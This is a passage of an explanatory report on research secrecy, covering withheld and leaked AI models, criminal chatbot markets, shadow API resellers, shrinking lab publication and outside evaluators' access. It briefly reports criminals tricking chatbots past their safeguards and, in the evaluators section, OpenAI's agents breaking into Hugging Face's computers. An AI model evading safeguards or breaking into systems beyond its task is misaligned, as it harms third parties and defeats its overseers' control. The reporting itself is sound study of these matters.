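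That expectation was badly wrong. The university dismissed him in January 2019. In December a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about 430,000 dollars. The verdict also confirmed the birth of a third edited child, which He had not announced, unlike the birth of the twins. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime in itself. He left prison in 2022 and soon openly set up a new laboratory in Beijing.

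His case supports the idea that scientists find permanent secrecy unrewarding, but it is the kind of case that would come to light. A clinic that edited embryos for wealthy parents would want discreet customers and no publicity, so it would have no reason to register its work or submit it to a journal. If such a clinic exists, a search for scientists like He would not find it.

### Who could have kept a secret

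These restraints caused a good deal of research to be abandoned or delayed, and some to move elsewhere lawfully. They also led to one near-case of open defiance, one proven secret experiment by an individual and one enormous secret programme run by a state. They are not known to have created a black market in research results. Harris used fraud to try to buy plague bacteria from a legitimate supplier, and he wanted the bacteria rather than research results.

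An academic who secretly broke the 1974 or 2012 pause would have needed colleagues, equipment and eventually a publication, and former laboratory members have had decades to talk. The lack of any reports of such violations is therefore fairly good evidence that most academics obeyed. It is much weaker evidence about private companies, which could lawfully keep the same experiments secret and whose staff sign confidentiality agreements.

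States can keep even large projects secret. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, and outsiders took 15 years to learn its size. A covert AI project could be far smaller. Its chips and electricity use might expose it sooner than a laboratory's equipment would, but a government hiding one would have the advantages Moscow had, including the power to imprison anyone who talked.

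## AI models that were withheld, copied, leaked or resold

Covert state projects leave few public traces, but AI companies have openly withheld individual models, usually after publishing a paper on how they built them. People who still wanted such a model had to build a copy, find a leaked one or get access through someone else.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent English. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released only the smallest, which had 124 million. It withheld the others, along with the training code and data, because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It then released the larger versions in stages over nine months while it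 studied the risks.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, points out that this could work only if other groups waited too. The computing for a copy cost about $25,000 to $50,000, which many laboratories could afford.

| 2019 | Developer | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters |
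| May | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 355 million |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Smaller versions of Grover, with the training code |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 774 million |
| August | Two Brown University students | A copy of the 1.5-billion version |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, a similar model with 1.6 billion |
| September | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | The largest Grover |
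| November | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion |

Readers found propaganda written by Grover, a fake-news generator, more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Its developers at first kept the largest version off the internet. But when researchers emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers, he looked up their names on Google and then sent them the model. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because defenders could not prepare for a model they had never studied.

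In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and intended to release it. He told Shevlane that the secrecy had attracted him, because "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing." OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain how people might misuse the model, but did not change his mind. Then a researcher at MIRI, the group that later drafted the superintelligence treaty, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that the field needed to get used to laboratories being cautious before they built anything more dangerous. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private. It later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

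The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their copy of OpenAI's model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that they wanted others to be able to build on the model, and that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy. They thought copying was so easy that withholding the model would only let attackers have it before everyone else. They broke no rule, since OpenAI's decision to withhold the model bound only OpenAI. Their copy scored slightly worse than the original on most tests, but better than the largest version OpenAI had released by then. The students had also rebuilt the training data, and people were still downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

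Google covered the computing for both Leahy and the Brown students, giving him about $43,000 worth and them about $500,000 worth. The students trained ten models, and the first was the best, so one attempt cost roughly $50,000. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how well its AI chips handled large models, but that it asked the students to release their model quietly to avoid bad press. A company that sells computing power has a commercial reason to help people copy a withheld model, and nothing in OpenAI's plan gave Google a reason to refuse.

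Other companies did hold back. Hugging Face, which now runs the main website for sharing AI models, and AI21 Labs in Israel followed OpenAI's timetable, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. The chip maker Nvidia published code for training a larger model but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane suggests that companies found it easier to wait because their managers can block a release, which universities rarely do. He calls OpenAI's staged release a partial success that kept an equivalent model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

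It is hard to tell whether those months prevented any harm. For OpenAI's own follow-up, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse and no sign that anyone had written code for it. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They warned that skilled groups, such as state agencies, would not plan in public. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its caution had worked and that the full release was safe. The finding is still believable for amateurs, who showed little understanding of the technology.

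Copying GPT-2 has since become very cheap. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) described code that trained the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20. Two months later the code's author, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, used a day of training to copy the 1.5-billion-parameter version for $672, between a fortieth and a seventieth of the 2019 cost. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-2 and cost many millions of dollars to train, so two students with a sponsor could not copy one in a summer. Most people who want such a model need somebody else's weights, or access to a computer that runs them.

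### The LLaMA leak

In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the website version came out, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Meta's LLaMA language models leaked even sooner, one week after Meta announced them on 24 February 2023. Meta had published a paper on the four models, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Somebody then posted a link on the anonymous forum 4chan to a torrent of the weights. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can also pass it on, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to remove the files and links, but defended its policy of sharing the models with approved researchers.

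Software for using the weights followed within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions much as ChatGPT did. They made it for under 600 dollars by training LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models.

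Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta had invited to apply for access, so Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak, although people often describe all this as the leak's result. The leak mattered more to hobbyists and companies, whom Meta's terms kept out. Meta had already published the method in its paper. The leak gave people the trained model, which had taken about three weeks to produce on 2,048 expensive chips. Because the download was free, there was little room for a black market in it, as with the encryption program PGP.

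In June 2023 two American senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticise the leak and ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have influenced that decision, but Meta also stood to gain by weakening competitors that charged for access.

### What criminal AI services sell

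In mid-2023 sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which they said would help with fraud and hacking. *Malla* (2024), an early study of this trade, examined 212 malicious services and projects and identified eight language models behind them, which came from legitimate developers. Other models were often hard to identify because many sellers ran the service on their own machines and did not say which model it used.

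In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) give the best account of what became of the trade in criminal chatbots. They searched a large archive of cybercrime forums, found 97,895 relevant discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by computer and read several thousand closely. Many forum users were curious about the chatbots and asked for free access, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. Discussion of them has declined since early 2024. When the people behind one well-known service closed it, they admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that it ran on GPT-J, a model anyone could download.

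Forum users turned instead to ordinary commercial chatbots and tried to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. By late 2024 they complained that such tricks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to downloaded models, which no company can update or cut off, but found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder unskilled criminals, and they found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new software flaw.

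They extended the search to July 2026 and found that criminals had taken up Anthropic's Claude for programming in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers had. Most used it for routine work, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Forum posts may understate what skilled people achieve, since people with profitable techniques have reason to keep them secret. The archive covers only the open underground, so it would also miss state hackers and professional gangs. But sellers on these forums have an incentive to boast, so the lack of convincing advertisements is fairly strong evidence about what was for sale there.

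### Free models as competition

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted the free alternatives to these services. They examined 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and classified 11,598 as uncensored, meaning the models lacked effective safeguards against producing harmful material. They tested a random sample of 84 and found all of them uncensored. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each.

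These figures do not measure criminal demand. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that many people have used for ordinary work. Its developer released it without safeguards. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller underground trade, with only 32 listings related to uncensored models across three criminal forums. Experienced users on those forums were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

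Free uncensored models limit what criminal services can charge, because a customer who could run one at home will pay only for convenience or for abilities the free model lacks. Free models therefore probably do more than the police to keep the criminal trade small. Because they give away much of what criminals would sell, a small black market does not mean that there is little misuse.

Some services do make money. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller who in 2023 charged $1 each for fake nude images of real women. They suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards are working, since a higher price would mean fewer people could make the images themselves.

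### Reselling access

The best-measured trade in restricted AI serves researchers. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic also refuses to sell in some countries. Middlemen now sell what Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call shadow APIs. An API lets one program use another, and the seller of a shadow API claims that it passes a customer's questions to a restricted model and returns the model's answers.

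Zhang and colleagues searched the code that researchers publish with their papers and identified 17 of these services. The services appeared in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Of 92 projects from two leading conferences in 2024 that used commercial language models this way, 21 used at least one shadow service. These scientists left the seller's address in public code, so the restriction did not push them into hiding.

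The sellers were more secretive, and individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study came out. Zhang and colleagues say that the resellers break both the developers' terms and Chinese rules on AI services. That puts the sellers' side of the trade closer to a black market. The buyers' side is a grey market, since their position is less clear and some may not have realised that they were doing anything wrong.

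Many customers did not get what they paid for. Zhang and colleagues checked which models were behind 24 connections offered by three popular services, by comparing the answers with known patterns from different models. Eleven connections failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but only about 37% through the shadow services. The test cannot prove which model was answering, and the 14 services that were not tested may be more or less honest. Many of the buyers apparently never noticed a problem, even though they were AI researchers and could in principle have judged the models by questioning them.

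Criminals cheat each other in the same way. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot services and, by 2026, a notable rise in sellers who took money for Claude access they did not have. Neither study found these sellers offering model weights or unpublished research.

### Accusations of copying

A customer can also use access to a model to build a competing one. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another, as Stanford did with Alpaca. Developers often do this lawfully with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using the answers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to build competing ones.

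In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had distilled its models by training on their answers. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, although its training data included web pages that contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said such companies often bought access through commercial resellers, one of which had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

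If that is right, the grey market that serves students also serves large companies. But Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which no outsider has publicly checked. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it cited the episode to support American export controls on chips, which it already favoured. Its count of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the other models improved. Distillation gives a company answers to train on, but not the weights or unpublished methods behind them, so the company still has to do much of its own research.

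### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to strengthen their defences. Mozilla's chief technology officer said the model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the latest version of the Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*.

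Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since its release. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly also had information from a data breach at another company. Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one vendor's systems.

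Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, and Anthropic did not confirm the account in those statements. The reports mention no sale. The members apparently wanted to try out unreleased models and had got into others before. If Bloomberg's account is accurate, they gained access to a model that stayed on computers Anthropic could control. The company can cut off such access once it discovers it, whereas Meta could not recall the LLaMA files. But a criminal group with the same access could have found many exploitable flaws in those weeks and sold them in an established market.

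*Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was offering the successor, Mythos 5, to more corporate security teams, with safeguards and mandatory human review. Wider lawful access should give fewer people a reason to break in. But it also increases the number of employees and contractors through whom outsiders could get in, as reportedly happened with one contractor in April.

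### Does anyone sell unpublished AI research?

None of these studies documents a market in unpublished AI research, with sellers, prices and repeat customers. The closest thing on the forums is a trade in tips for bypassing safeguards, and those tips lose their value within days. Hughes and colleagues note that the criminal underground has little money or skill for original research, so its members would be unlikely to buy a new training method.

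The likely buyers of restricted research are companies and governments, which have other ways to get it. A company can lawfully hire the person who did the research, and some people steal it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Ding seems to have wanted the material for his own business rather than to sell it. But a private sale between a researcher and a foreign laboratory could easily stay hidden, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against a black market in research than against one in criminal chatbots, whose sellers need to advertise.

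This record also comes from years when anyone could lawfully download a capable model, though the best free models were somewhat behind the best commercial ones. A treaty like MIRI's would stop developers from releasing better free models. Copies already downloaded would still work, so criminals would have little reason to pay for a model that was no better. They would have more reason to pay for a stolen model that was clearly better, and its price would probably rise as the free models became outdated.

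## AI companies that stopped publishing, and conferences that tried to set norms

The companies most likely to want unpublished AI research also do much of the research in the field, and until about 2023 they published a lot of it. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to figures that Sifted, a technology news site, took from the search company Zeta Alpha. These companies have since become far more secretive, though no law has required them to publish less.

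### How the companies closed up

OpenAI took the most conspicuous step in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with a technical report of about a hundred pages. The report covers the model's exam results and safety tests at length but omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. OpenAI had published most of these details, at least in outline, for GPT-3 three years earlier. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them this time.

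Google tightened its rules the same year. Its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google worried that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had gone further and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reprints part of the story, which also said that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind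 scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

Meta kept releasing model weights longer than the other big American companies, letting anyone download its Llama models. Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. Meta did not release that model's weights. But Hindustan Times reported in August that Meta had released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer.

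Counting papers doesn't measure this trend well, because a company can publish as many as before and leave out the few that matter. OpenAI's website listed 161 papers in 2023, going back to 2016, and the GPT-4 report would count as a publication despite what it left out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is a better measure because it scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new questions and companies. But companies were most secretive about training data and computing, which OpenAI also left out of the GPT-4 report. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, though IBM does not make the most capable models.

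### Commercial and safety motives

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the GPT-4 decision in an interview with The Verge. He said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would one day be so powerful that giving it away would be "a bad idea". But he also said that competition was a more important reason than safety for now.

Google's 2023 rule looks almost purely commercial. Researchers could publish a paper after the company had a chance to use the findings, but using a dangerous method in a product does not make it safer. DeepMind's embargo is open to the same criticism, because a six-month delay gives a company a useful head start over a competitor but very little protection against a method that criminals could use for years.

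DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This resembles the drug companies' unpublished trials much more than a safety measure. Researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too. That is harder to interpret, because it could have been ordinary caution about publishing flaws before anyone had fixed them, or a wish to avoid a public fight with a competitor.

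Commercial and safety motives are nearly impossible to separate for the most valuable secrets. A technique that halves the cost of training a frontier model is worth a lot of money to its owner, but it would also let less careful developers build such a model sooner. A company that cares only about money and one that cares only about safety would both keep it quiet. Asking companies for their reasons therefore reveals little. Looking at what they withhold when the two motives conflict, as with the unflattering results at DeepMind, reveals more.

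Some companies still publish important work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek kept its training data private, but the paper gave other developers much more to work with than the GPT-4 report had. A less famous company may gain more from the attention than it loses by helping competitors, a trade-off similar to the one Google once made.

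In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, all written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check the proofs and build on them, but the proofs don't show how to train the model. The release also advertised a method that OpenAI kept secret.

### How long the secrets last

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate measures performance, so it doesn't show that anyone has learned the closed companies' methods. Open developers might match a closed model by a different route, or by training on its answers. But the estimate suggests how long secrecy keeps a capability exclusive. If it is right, DeepMind's six-month embargo is longer than the usual lag, and outsiders will often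 have matched what a method can do by the time the paper comes out.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it to reason at length before replying. It didn't publish the training details, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, and Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, publicly acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. By announcing o1, OpenAI had also revealed that the approach worked, just as Howard Morland knew from the first hydrogen bomb test that there was a design to find.

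Secrets in other industries have usually lasted slightly longer. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American companies and found that competitors typically had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. This figure is only loosely comparable to Epoch's, because Mansfield measured when competitors knew the details and Epoch measured when they matched the performance.

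Secret research can leak when employees move to competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Their contracts may forbid them to take documents or reveal trade secrets, but they will still remember which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce most clauses that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

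Tighter publication rules might even speed this up by driving researchers away. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's rules may have weakened its appeal to people who joined to do science. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two in the summer of 2026. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from competitors, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind was also turning from open-ended research to commercial products, and any of these could also explain the drop.

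Employers can punish people who share too much. In 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. A company can fire someone without a trial, so it doesn't have to reveal the secret in court. But its contracts can't stop a competitor from finding the same method or an employee from leaving.

### What researchers say about publication rules

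In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about which restrictions they would accept (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 524 replied. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly.

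This is weaker support for restriction than it first appears, because the survey described the review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, and a researcher can welcome a discussion without accepting that anyone may forbid the paper. When asked about parts of their research, 84% said that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most thought that sharing code and training data, too, should be encouraged but not required.

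These answers fit the distinction between ideas and artefacts quite well. A rule against releasing weights would have offended relatively few of these researchers, but a rule against describing methods, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes for some research, would have gone against what most of them considered a basic duty. However, the survey took place while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, and opinions may have shifted since. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had fewer citations, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of the small group at the top of the field who could build a frontier model.

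Who enforces a restriction also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to guide advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, and the United Nations scored 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the score it got from the American public. A secrecy system run by the armed forces, like the Manhattan Project's, would start with very little trust from the researchers it restricted.

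AI researchers have also organised publicly against what they saw as a barrier to sharing. In 2018 more than 3,000 people signed a pledge not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a planned journal that would charge readers. They argued that the field already had good journals that were free to readers and authors. The publisher launched the journal anyway, in January 2019.

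The signatories were objecting to a paywall and gave up very little, because most important AI papers appear at conferences or as free preprints. The boycott shows that researchers can organise a protest quickly, but not that they would break a law. It is consistent with the history of cryptography, where researchers mostly fought restrictions openly.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest annual AI conferences, so its rules affect thousands of authors. In 2020 it became the first major AI conference to require every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ethics advisers also examined papers that worried the regular reviewers. The conference rejected four of its more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

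Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The statements covered subjects including privacy, bias, jobs and the environment. Some described specific harms to particular people, while others were very general. Most authors had never had to write such a statement, and a machine-learning expert may have no special insight into how a fraudster or a government would use a new algorithm.

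In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist of questions about possible harms, reproducibility and research ethics. Authors could answer "no" to a question and still have their paper accepted if they gave a reason. The checklist is less work for everyone and probably produces fewer empty paragraphs, but it also requires less thought about any one danger.

Neither version was designed to keep knowledge secret. An author who described a serious danger in the impact statement would normally publish the dangerous result in the same paper. The rules might have more influence before anyone submits a paper, by making authors wary of some subjects. Shevlane's thesis describes AI researchers avoiding controversial topics. A conference can't count papers that were never written, so four rejections may understate the effect of its rules. But authors may avoid controversy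 because they fear bad publicity, and the papers they drop are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

Conferences also have little power over authors who don't need them. Anyone whose paper is rejected can post it as a preprint the same day. Losing the conference credit matters a great deal to a doctoral student looking for a job, but hardly at all to a company that has decided not to publish.

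### Who decides what evaluators may publish

If companies stop publishing their methods, outside evaluators could still inspect the work and report on the risks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has done more of this than most evaluators. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information on how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which confidential information it could disclose.

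A more urgent case came that July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what they had.

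OpenAI redacted some information from METR and Redwood's report. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but they said it left out nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident, and said this worry affected some of their decisions about what to write and redact. A company can therefore influence a report without a right to veto it, because the evaluators hope to be invited back.

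In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened.

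Two unnamed people gave Reuters this account, and both companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It also said it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports, which confirms part of the account. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports and said it only redacted confidential information. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most technology companies put such clauses in contracts, but here the confidential information may be what the public needs to judge how dangerous a model is.

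On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The terms of access appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a reprint of a Reuters story. We compare them here with those of METR's earlier report.

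| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report of early 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information from several companies | Each company approves the release of its confidential information |
| Anthropic's first tier | What they need for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | The evaluators, but Anthropic can redact and they can publicly object |
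| Anthropic's third tier, so far used by METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Much the same as the second tier |

A METR project that began before these terms existed gave an early example in November of how redaction affects a report. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing the causes of the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and hand other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR and Anthropic about what was speeding up the research.

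OpenAI named its four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements with them as a pilot. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of assessors, similarly argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

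Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any trade secrets. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with their safety concerns.

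Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, the effect on their former colleagues may be similar, because an employee who is unsure what separates helping an evaluator from leaking a secret now has a good reason to say less.

All of this access is also voluntary. Leading AI companies promised independent evaluation when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but the accord doesn't specify how it should work. That same month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic could still sell the model, whereas a drug company that refused FDA review could not sell its drug.

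### Whom a publication restraint would bind

A new publication rule would most affect the people who still publish, including academics, researchers at small companies, and developers such as DeepSeek that describe their methods in detail. Many depend on conferences, grants or a public reputation, and they would find it hard to ignore a rule if breaking it put all three at risk. Researchers at the closed companies could no longer publish the papers their managers still allow. But the training methods behind the most capable American models are mostly unpublished already, so a rule against publishing them would change very little.

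Whether that makes the rule useless depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to stop methods from spreading to weaker groups, the rule would target roughly the right people. DeepSeek's paper showed every competent laboratory how to train a reasoning model, which OpenAI had tried not to reveal. But an American or European rule would not have stopped that paper, because DeepSeek is in China. And if the rule did silence open developers everywhere, the closed companies would probably extend their lead, since they can share results among hundreds of their own staff and hire people from each other.

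A government that wanted to slow the closed companies themselves would need other means. Managers can stop a project, and customers can refuse to buy. Regulators can make a release conditional on inspection. Employees have some power too, because they are harder to replace than in most other industries. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a project for the American military, and Google chose not to renew the contract. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. People don't always do what they say they will in a survey, and weapons provoke much stronger feelings than publication policy.

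A ban on the research itself, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would also require inspectors who could recognise a forbidden method. Six METR employees now have desks, computers and wide access inside Anthropic, which may be the closest outsiders have come to being such inspectors at a leading AI company. But they do not have access to the architecture of Anthropic's models, where an inspector would need to look for an advance like the transformer.
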